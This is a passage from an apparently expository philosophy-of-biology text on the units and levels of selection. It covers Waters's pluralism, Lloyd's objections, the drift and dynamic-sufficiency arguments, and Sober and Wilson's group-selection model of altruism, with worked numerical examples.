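Waters's realism is "tempered" because he gives up the idea that only one account of a selection process can be correct, though he still holds that accounts of selection can be false. No choice of level would make it true that S does well beside another S, or that selection favoured pale tails in the herd of deer. Even a gene-level model of the malaria case would be false if it presented the allele averages as a complete account of the causes, since at equilibrium it would omit the two processes that are killing children.

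This separates him from Sterelny and Kitcher, who gave up on targets of selection and held that every selection process has a fully adequate account in terms of genes. Lloyd points out that Waters thinks of selection as a force that acts on something, and she doesn't count him among those who want to reduce everything to the level of genes. According to Boucher, philosophers generally see no room for such a position, because they think model pluralism leads to either anti-realism or conventionalism.

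The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a distinction that helps to show why "conventionalism" is a poor label for Waters's view. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he separated scientists' decisions into conventions and volitional bifurcations. Choosing between metres and yards is a convention. It makes no difference to what anyone ends up knowing, because every result in one system can be converted into the other. Volitional bifurcations are decisions that lead to bodies of knowledge that are not equivalent, such as a decision about what science should aim for.

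In the sickle-cell case alone, the choice of level looks much like the choice between metres and yards, because anyone can convert the three genotype fitnesses into the four allele fitnesses and back. If nothing more were involved, "convention" would be a fair description of the choice, but also a harmless one, since measuring a table in yards doesn't change its length.

Whether groups of mice die out for lack of fertile males is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on which vocabulary a biologist prefers. This is a problem for people who call the choice of level a convention, because they usually make the stronger claim, as Dugatkin and Reeve did, that no fact is at stake.

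The choice of level can also affect what biologists discover. A biologist who thinks in terms of groups has reason to find out how often groups go extinct. One who thinks in terms of alleles is likely to notice when two alleles in the same animal have unequal success, because the gene-level model has a separate number for each. A model that assigns one fitness to the whole mouse needs an extra rule about sperm to represent the same fact. Because the choice of level can affect research in these ways, it has something in common with Reichenbach's second kind of decision, even when the finished models can be translated into each other.

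### The 1990 paper and the 2005 reply

Waters had been more dismissive a year before he published his paper on tempered realism. He, Kitcher and Sterelny wrote in *The Illusory Riches of Sober's Monism*, a reply to Sober, that asking about the real unit of selection was "an exercise in muddled metaphysics". They thought philosophers and biologists should stop quibbling about it and turn to more serious projects.

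The charge of quibbling is defensible if the "real unit" means the one correct place to draw the line around what is selected. It is much too harsh as a judgment on the research, since people who argue about levels often want to know whether groups die out or whether males compete through their sperm. The three authors wrote in the same paper that biologists could ask and answer such questions "entirely within the genic point of view". If these are real questions, much of what they called quibbling was ordinary science.

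Lloyd criticized this paper at length in 2005, and Waters made a more modest case for pluralism in his reply that year. Lloyd wrote in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* that Waters now agreed with her that only a single cause operates in these models. He claimed that the models divide the same causal process at different points. When a child with two normal copies dies of malaria, a biologist can describe the event as the failure of an AA genotype in a malarial region or as the failure of a copy of A that sat beside another A in that region. On this view, theorists who argue about levels are not disagreeing about which causes exist. Waters supported this view with the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, which ties causes to the results of interventions. Lloyd was not persuaded, mainly because she thinks that gene-level models take their causes from models at higher levels.

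The 1990 paper also described the alternative models as "equally adequate", which needs qualifying too. Two models can be equally true without being equally useful, and gene-level models can be very awkward to work with. For one gene with two alleles, the gene-level model needs only one more fitness than the genotype model, four rather than three. If two genes, each with two alleles, affect survival together, there are nine possible genotypes, so the genotype model needs nine fitnesses. In the gene-level model, an allele's environment includes the other copy of its gene, which can be either of two alleles, and the pair of alleles at the other gene, which can be any of three combinations. Each gene therefore has two alleles in six possible environments, which requires twelve fitnesses, or 24 for both genes. Adding sex and type of group, as in the mice, would double that number twice.

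Gathering the data is no easier. The share of copies in each environment changes whenever the allele frequencies do, so a researcher has to recalculate it for every generation. A copy of S is paired with another S only in a child with the SS genotype, so to get the figure of 0.2 for the gene-level model, a field team would have to count how many of these children reached adulthood. It would get the figure for the genotype model the same way.

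## Whether gene-level models borrow their causes from higher levels

Elisabeth Lloyd's main objection to gene-level models is that they depend on numbers, such as the 0.2 for S paired with another S, that biologists get by studying genotypes. Lloyd sees the gene-level model as the genotype model with its parts renamed. If so, it doesn't give pluralists a second account of the causes to accept.

### Choosing how to divide the environment

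Lloyd's argument starts from a practical problem. The surroundings of a gene copy in a wild mouse have countless features, including the mouse's sex, colour and birthplace, and whether its group contains a fertile male. A gene-level theorist has to sort the copies by the features that affect their success and ignore the rest. Waters sorted copies of the t-allele by the allele each was paired with, the mouse's sex and its group, and Lloyd asks how he knew that groups mattered.

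He knew because Lewontin and Dunn had already studied what happens to groups. Lloyd argues that this always happens. Each feature a gene-level theorist must include matches an interactor in a hierarchical model, which recognizes interactors at several levels. Sorting gene copies by their neighbours matches treating genotypes as interactors, and sorting them by group matches treating groups as interactors.

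Pluralists even suggested finding these features with tools designed to find interactors. Waters proposed adapting Lloyd's own statistical criterion. Sterelny and Kitcher proposed adapting the philosopher Robert Brandon's use of screening off. One factor screens off another if, once we know the first, knowing the second doesn't help us predict the outcome. For example, once we know how fast a deer runs, knowing its genotype may not help us predict whether it will escape.

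So pluralists can't dismiss the debates about interactors, because they need the results. Lloyd is clearly right about this, but she also draws a more ambitious conclusion about causes. When a group of mice dies out for lack of fertile males, she thinks the cause is an interaction between the group and its surroundings. Calling the group part of an allele's environment does not, in her view, move that interaction to the level of genes. She concludes that the gene-level model adds no causes of its own.

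Lloyd suspects that pluralists assume that whatever has a fitness value in a model is what acts. She reports a remark by the philosopher Rob Cummins that scientists often revise their causal account when they change the variables in a model. They do so when the new variables can represent distinctions that the old ones couldn't, but in the sickle-cell case both models represent the same facts.

Lloyd does accept the pluralist conclusion for the small number of cases that involve extended phenotypes, Dawkins's term for a gene's effects outside the body that carries it, such as a beaver's dam. So she can't think that the idea of two correct accounts is incoherent.

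### Facts that neither model owns

Waters replied that both the gene-level model and the diploid model, which tracks pairs of alleles, use facts from many levels. *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, by Lloyd and her co-authors, quotes him as writing, "It is not as if the diploid model owns the information above the alleles." He added that the same is true of the gene-level model and the information below the genotype. Any model of selection has to include facts about the environment, and he denied that this makes the gene-level model derivative.

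A gene-level monist, who thinks that selection only acts on alleles, could make Lloyd's complaint against genotype models. A genotype model of the mice has to include the rate at which males with one copy of t pass it on, about 90% of their offspring, which biologists learn by following alleles from fathers to pups. The monist could conclude that the genotype model borrows its causes from the gene level and that "genotype" is just a name for two alleles and their neighbourhood. She could say the same about sickle-cell selection, because the genotype model can't predict the next generation of children without a rule about alleles, namely that AS parents pass on each one half the time.

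Lloyd accepts the premise. She writes that purely genotypic models are also faulty because they need information about how alleles separate when sperm and eggs form.

The monist's conclusion doesn't follow. Having the AS genotype can protect a child from malaria even if predicting the next generation requires facts about sperm. But if borrowing doesn't count against treating genotypes as causes, it shouldn't count against treating alleles as causes either. *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* describes the two types of model as "derivative from one another", which seems to give up the asymmetry the objection needs.

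Lloyd could answer that she never wanted an asymmetry. She denies being a monist who thinks that only the genotype model gives the true cause, and she favours a pluralism in which an adequate account must describe several levels together. That is a reasonable view of how to model selection, but many monists also want a single account that includes several levels, and needing such an account doesn't show that Waters's gene-level description is false.

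### Whether the order of discovery matters

The rejoinder relies heavily on history. Researchers who studied the sickle-cell gene in 1923 and 1947 used a diploid model. Lewontin and Dunn used three models for the t-allele, one each for sperm, genotypes and groups. Williams, by contrast, advised biologists not to look for higher-level effects unless gene-level models had proved inadequate, and many treated this advice as a law. People who believed that groups might matter developed the methods for detecting group effects. *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* claims that gene-level theorists have never found a higher-level cause that hierarchical theorists had missed, and challenges Waters to name a case in which they did.

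This is a good reason to fund people who look for group effects, but it is much weaker evidence about which models are true. Naval doctors learned that lemons prevent scurvy more than a century before chemists isolated vitamin C. Knowing about lemons helped the chemists, but vitamin C is just as much a cause of recovery even though it was discovered later. The mouse case is also a counterexample to the idea that discovery always starts at the higher level, since one of the three effects of t is on competition among sperm.

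A defender of Lloyd could object that the chemists learned something new from new experiments, whereas we learn nothing new about malaria by converting three genotype fitnesses into four allele fitnesses. That is a better argument than the one from dates. The rejoinder similarly argues that a derived model can't contain anything the original lacked.

But by the same logic, if the causal claims in the genotype model are true, and the gene-level claims follow from them, then the gene-level claims are also true. Waters's view doesn't require them to describe an *additional* cause.

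He does need the causal claims to follow, not just the numbers. In the herd of deer, the pale-tail allele's fitness of 0.7 follows from the survival figures, but the claim that pale tails help deer survive does not. The gene-level account of sickle-cell selection is better supported, because replacing one of a child's alleles while leaving the other alone would change the child's chance of surviving. This is equally good evidence about what alleles do whether biologists first studied alleles or genotypes.

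Three of Lloyd's co-authors, Matthew Dunn, Jennifer Cianciolo and Costas Mannouris, examined Waters's claim that the models divide the same causal process at different points. They argue that if he only meant that what is labelled "environment" in one model is labelled "interactor" in the other, he would be swapping synonyms. If the models assigned different fitnesses to the same case and both fitted the data, they would represent different causal processes, but Waters doesn't claim that. They think the most charitable reading, between these two, is that the gene-level model draws a line between two alleles that the genotype model treats as a unit, and that both models contain the same causal information.

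Dunn, Cianciolo and Mannouris find this too weak to support a notion of genic causes, but it does seem to describe Waters's position accurately. Model pluralism requires only two correct ways of describing the same causes. They do show that a pluralist should stop talking as if the gene-level model described separate causes.

### Whether the models disagree about drift

Lloyd and Waters agreed that in some cases there is no factual difference between the two kinds of model. Brandon and Nijhout (2006), in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, argued that gene-level models make false predictions. If they were right, we could reject these models without a theory of causation.

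Brandon and Nijhout's argument depends on genetic drift, which is change in allele frequencies due to chance. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as 10 coin tosses are more likely than 1,000 to give 70% heads. They discuss a case with two alleles, A and a. The mixed genotype Aa has a fitness of 1, while AA and aa each have a fitness of 1 − s, with s = 0.5. At equilibrium, each allele has a frequency of 50%.

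As in the sickle-cell case, the alleles have the same average fitness at equilibrium, so a gene-level model based on averages shows no selection. Brandon and Nijhout concluded that the gene-level theorist has to expect drift to determine the allele frequencies, whereas the genotype model correctly predicts that selection will keep them near 50%.

They supported this with a rule of thumb from population genetics. If N is the effective number of breeding individuals, selection dominates when 4Ns is at least 10, and drift dominates when it is at most 0.1. In between, neither dominates. With 100 individuals, 4Ns is 200 at every allele frequency, so selection dominates. For the gene-level model, they replaced s with s*, the disadvantage of A relative to a. If p is the frequency of A, then:

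s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s)

They then applied the same limits of 10 and 0.1 to 4Ns*.

Weinberger (2011), in *Is There an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*, replied that they had changed the quantity without converting the limits. Suppose Sara runs "much faster" than Mike if she is faster by at least 1 kilometre per hour. In miles, that limit is about 0.62 miles per hour. Someone who kept the 1 could find that Sara is much faster in kilometres but not in miles, even though the difference between their speeds is the same.

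When p is above 0.5, the converted limit for selection to dominate is (2p − 1) / (0.4N + p − 1). The table shows both methods applied to a population of 100 with s = 0.5.

| Frequency of A | s* | 4Ns* | Verdict with the old limits | Converted limit for s* | Verdict with the converted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | drift dominates | 0 | none |
| 51% | 0.013 | 5.3 | neither dominates | 0.0005 | selection dominates |
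| 55% | 0.065 | 25.8 | selection dominates | 0.0025 | selection dominates |

With the converted limit, the gene-level model leads to the same conclusion as the genotype model as soon as the population leaves equilibrium. At exactly 50%, s* is zero however strong selection is, so the gene-level model supports no conclusion. Weinberger points out that this is different from making a false prediction.

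As in the sickle-cell case, the full formulas for the averages also predict the return to equilibrium. If drift raises A from 50% to 55%, they predict that A will fall to about 53.3% in the next generation, as the genotype fitnesses do. We would expect A to remain at 55% only if we assumed that the alleles stayed equally fit, and that assumption contradicts the formula for s*.

Waters's model avoids the problem even at exactly 50%, because it still shows selection within each genic environment. If Brandon and Nijhout's argument had succeeded, it would have shown that a model based on the averages is wrong about what holds the population at equilibrium, but not that selection acts only on genotypes.

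Weinberger still prefers the genotype model because it contains more information. Different sets of genotype fitnesses can give the same allele averages. According to *Maximum likelihood estimates under k-allele models with selection can be numerically unstable* (2009), a model of heterozygote advantage, in which the mixed genotype does best, is mathematically equivalent to a frequency-dependent model that can apply to haploid organisms, which have only one copy of each gene. In Brandon and Nijhout's case, the average fitness of A is 1 − 0.5p. A type of bacterium could have the same fitness without any mixed genotype, because its members compete for the same food and do worse as they become more common.

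So even the complete formulas for the averages don't identify the causes. But sorting the copies by neighbour distinguishes these two cases, since a gene in a haploid bacterium has no second copy beside it. Weinberger's criticism therefore succeeds against the averages but gives much less reason to reject Waters's model.

### How many variables a model needs

Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008) give another argument against equivalence in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*. They argue that allele frequencies are often not dynamically sufficient, meaning that the current frequencies, together with fixed quantities such as fitnesses, are not enough to predict the frequencies in the next generation.

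One of their examples is a self-fertilizing population. Without selection, the share of mixed genotypes halves every generation while the allele frequencies stay the same. With selection, the current allele frequencies are no longer enough to predict even later allele frequencies. Suppose a plant's genotypes have the fitnesses from the sickle-cell case: 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

| | Random mating | After one generation of self-fertilization |
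|---|---|---|
| AA seedlings | 6,400 | 6,800 |
| AS seedlings | 1,600 | 800 |
| SS seedlings | 100 | 500 |
| Share of S before selection | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Share of S after selection | 11.1% | 7.1% |

The two populations start with the same allele frequencies and the same genotype fitnesses, but S declines in only one of them. The formulas for W_A and W_S are based on random pairing, so they give the wrong answer for the self-fertilizing plants.

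Lloyd and colleagues also discuss a model of parents helping their offspring in which the allele frequencies aren't enough to predict even which allele will spread. Suppose only AA parents help. Helping adds 0.4 to the fitness of their offspring, and being a helper lowers an individual's own fitness by 0.1. If all the parents are Aa, nobody helps, and A falls from 50% to 48.7% in the next generation. If half are AA and half are aa, half of the parents help, and A rises from 50% to 53.2%. This is a serious problem for Dugatkin and Reeve's attempt to represent all these forms of selection with one condition on allele frequencies.

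A gene-level theorist can fix the plant model by recording how many copies of each allele are in each genic environment. After self-fertilization, 1,000 of the 1,800 copies of S are paired with another S, compared with 200 under random mating. With these counts and the four fitnesses, the model correctly predicts 7.1%. But, as Lloyd would point out, the counts are genotype frequencies in another form. The alternative is to remeasure the allele fitnesses every generation, but Lloyd notes in her 2005 paper that this would produce a new model each time and no predictions.

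This defeats the claim that allele frequencies and allele fitnesses always make up a complete, self-contained model, but it doesn't settle what selection acts on. To predict how many people in a town will catch flu, we need to know both what share of them are vaccinated and whether the unvaccinated people live together. The vaccine still works in individual bodies, even though the prediction requires information about households.

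Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's gene-level model, like Waters's, gives an allele a separate fitness for each neighbour. Lloyd and colleagues object that these fitnesses mix an animal's survival with the share of its sperm that carry the allele. Suppose half of the male mice with one copy of t survive, and 90% of their sperm carry t. If we count a fair share, half of a surviving male's sperm, as 1, then t has a fitness of 0.9 and the normal allele has 0.1. Each fitness does mix the two processes, but we can recover both from the pair. The average of the two fitnesses is the survival rate of 0.5, and t's share of their total is its 90% share of the sperm. The objection gives biologists a good reason to measure survival and sperm share separately, but it does not show that the gene-level fitnesses misrepresent either one.

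Genotype frequencies can fail the same test of sufficiency. When the number of offspring depends on the combination of parents, fitness belongs to mating pairs, not single genotypes. In a population that breeds continuously, genotypes that reproduce early spread while the population is growing and decline while it is shrinking, even if the animals don't change. Lloyd and colleagues say that such a model has no genotype fitness parameter. If causes could not depend on facts from another level, genotypes would not be causes either.

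They don't claim to have ruled out every equivalence between models. They also recommend a "pragmatic pluralism" about which models to develop, because nobody knows in advance which one will fit a given case. A monist could accept that advice, since it concerns how to look for the correct account, not how many there are.

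## Group selection and the charge that averages hide causes

The debate about levels of selection also concerns organisms and groups, where the subject is usually altruism. In biology, an altruist is an organism whose behaviour raises the fitness of others and lowers its own. Its motives don't matter, so even a parasite can be an altruist.

It is hard to see how restraint in breeding could spread. The philosophers Sterelny and Griffiths, in *Sex and Death* (1999), imagine rabbits that differ in how soon they start to breed. Warrens where most rabbits wait do much better in harsh winters, because most rabbits in the other warrens starve. But a rabbit that breeds early in a warren where most wait benefits from the others' restraint without the disadvantage of waiting, so its descendants will gradually take over. Rabbits also have shorter generations than warrens and are far more numerous, so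 selection among rabbits has more chances to act and more variation to act on.

Biologists accepted that selection among groups was possible. In the 1970s Michael Wade selected whole groups of flour beetles, and properties of the groups changed in response. But most biologists came to believe that group selection was effective only in unusual circumstances. In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that it is an important force in evolution and can explain altruism.

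### Losing ground in both groups and gaining overall

*The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys 2003) sets out their simplest example in full. It has 200 organisms in two groups of 100, one with 20 altruists and the other with 80. If nobody helped, every organism would have 10 offspring. Each altruist has one fewer, but its help allows the other 99 members of its group to have five more in total. Offspring behave as their parent did.

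| | Group with 20 altruists | Group with 80 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 | 10 − 1 + 5 × 79/99 = 12.99 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01 | 10 + 5 × 80/99 = 14.04 |
| Offspring of all the altruists | 199 | 1,039 |
| Offspring of all the selfish individuals | 881 | 281 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| Share of altruists | 20% → 18.4% | 80% → 78.7% |

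The first row has 19 and 79, rather than the 20 and 80 in the second, because an altruist gets nothing from its own help. Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. But altruists produce 1,238 of the two groups' 2,400 offspring, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.6%.

Sober and Wilson treat this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses or disappears in the whole. They compare it with a simplified version of a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30% of its applicants, while 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60%. Neither department treats women differently from men, but together they accept 57 men and only 33 women.

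The gain in altruists can't last if the groups stay separate, because selfish individuals would eventually take over both. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups merge after each round and then form new ones. The new groups must also differ in their proportion of altruists for the gain to continue. The next table keeps 100 altruists and 100 selfish individuals and changes only how the altruists are divided between the groups.

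| Altruists in the two groups | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish individual | Altruists in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 11.47 | 12.53 | 47.8% |
| 30 and 70 | 11.88 | 12.12 | 49.5% |
| 20 and 80 | 12.38 | 11.62 | 51.6% |
| 0 and 100 | 14 | 10 | 58.3% |

The population has 2,400 offspring in every row, because each altruist gives up one offspring and gives the others five more. The rows differ only in who gets the help.

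Relatives are the most obvious source of uneven groups. One of Sober and Wilson's examples is a parasite that lives in ants and must enter a cow to complete its life cycle. Some of the parasites invade the ant's brain and make it wait at the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. These parasites die, but the others in the ant benefit, and many of the others carry the same genes as those that die because the parasites multiplied asexually before they entered the ant.

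### What counts as a group

Sober and Wilson define a group very permissively, as a set of individuals that affect one another's fitness with respect to some trait and don't affect the fitness of anyone outside the set. Wilson calls this a trait group. The beavers behind a dam form one with respect to dam-building, including any that never work on the dam. A herd of deer doesn't form one with respect to speed if each deer's speed affects only its own fitness.

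Such a group can be small and short-lived. In a thought experiment from Wilson and Sober (1994), retold by Sterelny and Griffiths, crickets live on lily pads and row between them in pairs on dead leaves. Pairs that coordinate well reach the next pad sooner. Wilson and Sober count each pair as an interactor, even if the two crickets share only one trip. The definition also covers families. If a chimpanzee shares food only with her offspring, she and her offspring are a group with respect to food-sharing.

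On Wilson and Sober's definition, group selection is much more common than many biologists had thought. These biologists had explained help among relatives by kin selection, in which a gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives who are likely to carry copies of it, and they regarded this as an alternative to group selection. Wilson and Sober count it as a kind of group selection, because families are groups and those with more helpers raise more young.

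Gildenhuys finds the definition too loose. It would count aquatic animals as a group if their swimming affected one another's fitness, and he finds it hard to believe that such a set plays any role in evolution. He also thinks the definition omits the most important part of the model, which is that something *confines* the animals' interactions to their own group. The selfish individuals in the first group would benefit from having 80 altruists as neighbours, but they have no access to them. This second objection seems right, but adding the confinement to the definition easily meets it.

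### The averaging fallacy

Across both groups, altruists have 12.38 offspring on average and selfish individuals have 11.62. In Sober and Wilson's view, selection within groups favours selfishness, selection between groups favours altruism, and the averages reflect only the combined result. They use the term "averaging fallacy" for the inference from these averages that altruists are the fitter individuals and that altruism therefore spread by individual selection, like any other advantageous trait.

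They compare the two processes to two people pushing a billiard ball in different directions. If the ball rolls slowly east, we can work out the net force on it, but not whether one person pushed it gently east or one pushed hard to the east while the other pushed nearly as hard to the west. Similarly, if the groups had about 27 and 73 altruists, both types would average about 12 offspring. The averages would not reveal any selection, although altruists would be becoming less common within each group and the second group would be growing much faster than the first.

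The analogy supports less than Sober and Wilson want it to. We know that there were two pushes because there were two people. A physicist who has only the net force can resolve it into components in any number of ways, and the components need not correspond to separate pushes. A monist therefore can't use the analogy to show that dividing the causes into "within groups" and "between groups" is the only correct division.

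The charge against the averages is sound even without the analogy. If one altruist in the second group stopped helping, it would still get the same help from the other 79 altruists, so it would have 13.99 offspring instead of 12.99. An altruist in the first group that did the same would have 10.96 instead of 9.96. Helping therefore leaves every altruist with exactly one fewer offspring, but a comparison of the averages makes it look as if altruism gives them 0.77 more.

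Averages are more misleading here than in the sickle-cell case, where copies of A and copies of S had the same mix of neighbours. Four in five altruists live in the better group, but only one in five selfish individuals do. So the difference between their averages mixes the effect of altruism on the altruist with the benefit of living among altruists.

Suppose, for comparison, that animals with an efficient gut have 12.38 offspring whichever group they live in, and all the others have 11.62. With the original grouping, the efficient gut spreads as altruism does, from 50% to 51.6%. If we instead divide each type evenly between the two groups, the gut still rises to 51.6%, but altruism falls to 47.8%. Describing both cases as individual selection for the fitter type leaves out the fact that altruism's spread depends on how the animals are grouped.

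### Putting the group into the environment

However, an individual-level model can include more than averages. Sterelny and Griffiths use the pukeko, an Australasian swamphen that often breeds communally, to show how an individualist can redescribe group selection. The dominant birds let subordinates breed, and harmonious groups defend their territory better than others. A group selectionist can say that selection among families produced this tolerance, while an individualist can say that tolerance benefits an individual pukeko when the birds around it are tolerant too. The individualist's description treats the other birds as part of each bird's environment, much as Waters treats one allele as part of another's.

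The pukekos are an easy case, because a bird has no obvious reason to stop being tolerant. Altruism is harder. Sterelny and Griffiths admit that crude individualist models of it commit the averaging fallacy, but they argue that a more careful model avoids it. As Boucher explains, they imagine beavers that differ in their willingness to build dams, and they divide each beaver's fitness into two components, one for the group it lives in and one for its role in that group. We can divide fitness the same way using Sober and Wilson's numbers.

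| | Number | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individuals with 80 altruists in their group | 20 | 14.04 |
| Altruists in the same group | 80 | 12.99 |
| Selfish individuals with 20 altruists in their group | 80 | 11.01 |
| Altruists in the same group | 20 | 9.96 |

Both types have 3.03 more offspring in the second group than in the first. In either group, an altruist has 1.05 fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour. This is slightly more than the 1 offspring the altruist gives up by helping, because the neighbour also receives a little of that help. The fittest individuals are the selfish ones in the second group and the least fit are the altruists in the first, but both are rare.

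The two components also explain the averages. The better group contains 80% of altruists and 20% of selfish individuals, a difference of 60 percentage points, so altruists gain 60% of 3.03, or 1.82, from where they live. They lose 1.05 through their role, which leaves an advantage of 0.77. So a model that gives fitnesses only to individuals can show two opposed effects, which come from the same facts as Sober and Wilson's two processes.

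Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, gave general formulas for moving between the two kinds of model. For a group of n individuals with i altruists, let α be the number of offspring per altruist and β the number per selfish individual. The multilevel model uses the group's total output, π, and the altruists' share of it, φ. Then:

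π = iα + (n − i)β

φ = iα / π

We can also start from the group-level numbers and recover the others:

α = φπ / i

β = (1 − φ)π / (n − i)

In the first group, 20 × 9.96 + 80 × 11.01 gives an output of 1,080, and the altruists' share is 199/1,080, or 18.4%. Conversely, dividing 18.4% of 1,080 among the 20 altruists gives 9.96 again. The formulas for α and β each divide by the number of individuals of the type in question, so there must be at least one. Both models also require the number of groups of each kind.

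Each version makes different facts easy to see. The group-level numbers show that altruists lose share in every group and that groups with more altruists have more offspring. The individual-level numbers make it easier to see what would happen if groups formed at random. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith suggest imagining the last member to join a group. If the group already has i altruists, the newcomer can expect 9 + 5i/99 offspring as an altruist and 10 + 5i/99 as a selfish individual. Selfishness brings one more expected offspring whatever i is, so random grouping always leads to the loss of altruism.

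Gildenhuys, by contrast, writes that random groups can sustain altruism if the benefit to others is large enough compared with the altruist's loss. That isn't true of this model. With random grouping, both types have the same number of altruists among their neighbours on average, so even altruists that each gave the others 500 offspring would still average one fewer offspring than non-altruists. Altruism could survive random grouping only if altruists got back enough of the benefit of their own acts to make up for their loss.

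### Sober and Wilson's answer

Sober and Wilson said that Sterelny and Griffiths's model still couldn't answer what they called the basic question about group selection, which is whether a trait can evolve by benefiting whole groups even if it gives its bearers no advantage, or a disadvantage, within them. They said the model can be used to list the results of selection and sometimes to predict them, but not to identify their causes.

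This is hard to reconcile with the model's results. Altruists do worse than their neighbours in each group, but everyone does better in the group with more altruists, and altruism spreads because most altruists live there. The answer to the basic question is therefore yes. An individualist may prefer to avoid the phrase "benefiting the group", but in this example a benefit to the group is just the sum of the benefits to its members.

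Boucher suggests that pluralists could instead dismiss the question, because it assumes an objective answer about which entities benefit from a trait. But a pluralist who wants to remain a realist need not go that far. The number of offspring in each group is an objective fact, and both models include it.

Lloyd's complaint about borrowed causes also applies to groups. In *Altruism*, a review of *Unto Others*, Sesardic (1999) puts it as a dilemma for people who want to explain everything at a lower level. If they use only the averages, they can't explain why groups have the traits they have. If they add components for the environment of an individual or gene, they are copying the multilevel theory under another name. The first half is convincing. The second half is an objection to calling the individual-level model a *rival* theory, but Sterelny and Griffiths claimed that the two accounts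 are equivalent.

### Gildenhuys's reading of the model

Gildenhuys accepts Sober and Wilson's model but thinks they misunderstand how it works. He denies that any force of group selection acts between the two groups. He argues first that the calculation has no term for group fitness. It starts with the fitnesses of four classes (altruists and selfish individuals in each group), and we can only get a figure for a whole group by adding up its members' offspring afterwards. He also argues that the four classes are the right units for causal reasoning, because the members of a class are all exposed to the same causes, unlike the members of a group.

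The order of the calculation can't settle whether groups have a causal role. With Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's formulas, we can start from the group outputs of 1,080 and 1,320 and derive the fitnesses of the individuals. If starting from individuals showed that groups have no causal role, starting from groups would show the same about individuals.

His point about reproduction is more serious. In standard cases of natural selection, fit individuals produce more individuals like themselves. The group with 80 altruists doesn't do this, because it dissolves and its members' offspring mix with everyone else's before new groups form. When Sober and Wilson say that this group is fitter, they mean that it produces more *organisms*. But an interactor in Hull's sense doesn't have to reproduce. It only has to affect replication by acting as a whole, and the two sides disagree about whether the group does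 this.

Gildenhuys also thinks Sober and Wilson have misread Simpson's paradox. They say that altruists can increase because the two groups contribute unequal numbers of offspring, just as the two departments contribute unequal numbers of successful applicants. He shows that the paradox doesn't require unequal contributions by inventing two departments that each accept 50 people. Physics accepts 43 of 72 men and 7 of 11 women, while English accepts 13 of 32 men and 37 of 93 women. Each department accepts men and women at nearly the same rate, and 104 of each applied in total, but 56 men got in and only 44 women.

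He is right about the paradox, but his example doesn't carry over to the altruists. His departments have different numbers of applicants, so they can accept equal numbers of people at different rates. Sober and Wilson's groups start out the same size. Suppose that food is limited, so that exactly 1,200 young survive in each group, and that altruistic and selfish young are equally likely to survive. The groups then contribute equally, and altruists make up 18.4% of one half of the next generation and 78.7% of the other. Their overall share is 48.6%, less than the 50% they started with. In this model, altruism spreads only if the group with more altruists contributes more offspring.

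Gildenhuys makes a better point when he compares the case with Berkeley. Being a man had no effect on anyone's chance of admission, whereas altruism does affect reproduction. He thinks altruism is more like the contraceptive pills in a well-known example. The pills can cause blood clots directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of clots. Altruism similarly reduces the altruist's own reproduction but helps other altruists and selfish competitors. Adding up these effects over both groups, he finds that altruism brings altruists a net gain of 238 offspring and selfish individuals a gain of 162.

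This is a good causal account, and it separates effects that the averages combine, but it doesn't clearly exclude the multilevel account. Gildenhuys says his reading isn't reductionist, because altruism can spread only if the population divides into uneven groups. He also allows for group selection, though not for altruism. A population that regularly splits into family groups can keep its altruists, while one that mixes evenly will lose them and end up with 10 offspring per head. Selection could then favour populations that split in this way over those that don't. That would be selection for a tendency to divide, which is a property of the whole population.

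### Whether the dispute survives translation

In 2002, Sober and Wilson replied to Kerr and Godfrey-Smith and distinguished two kinds of pluralism. In the passage Boucher quotes, a "pluralism of perspectives" means that people can represent one process in several compatible ways, and the choice between equivalent models is a matter of convention. The other kind is about "what happens in nature", where different selection processes occur in different combinations. Sober and Wilson insist that it is a question of fact whether group selection helped a particular trait to evolve.

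They also conceded that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had avoided the crudest form of the averaging fallacy, and they denied ever having claimed that individual-level statements always fail to explain or to capture causes. They saw no reason why a multilevel theorist shouldn't use individual fitnesses too. But they thought the analysis lacked a clear statement that whether group selection occurs is a matter of fact. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had deliberately left that issue aside and asked only how the two kinds of model are related.

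Part of the remaining disagreement is verbal, because the two sides use the same phrases for different things.

| Phrase | What a multilevel theorist means | What someone who averages means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection | Some individuals do better than others in the same group | Individuals of one type do better on average in the whole population |
| Genic selection | Some alleles do better than others in the same organism | One allele does better on average in the whole population |

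Individual selection in the first sense works against altruism, and in the second sense favours it, and both statements are true of the same 2,400 offspring. Two people may therefore agree about everything that happened even if one says that altruism evolved by individual selection and the other says that it evolved in spite of individual selection. The t-allele's success among a male's sperm is genic selection in both senses. The spread of S because AS children resist malaria is genic selection only in the second sense, since both alleles in a child live or die together.

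The two vocabularies aren't equally informative. Whenever a trait spreads by selection, its bearers do better on average, so in the second sense nothing could count as evidence that a trait spread *against* individual selection. Sesardic thinks this is how opponents of group selection changed the subject without noticing. They first said that group selection was possible but needed rare conditions. When apparent examples turned up, they redescribed each one in terms of individuals and concluded that it wasn't group selection. He notes that in 1981 Dawkins was willing to use mathematical models to decide whether one of his own examples involved group selection, but by 1994 he was dismissing groups as too short-lived to be interesting.

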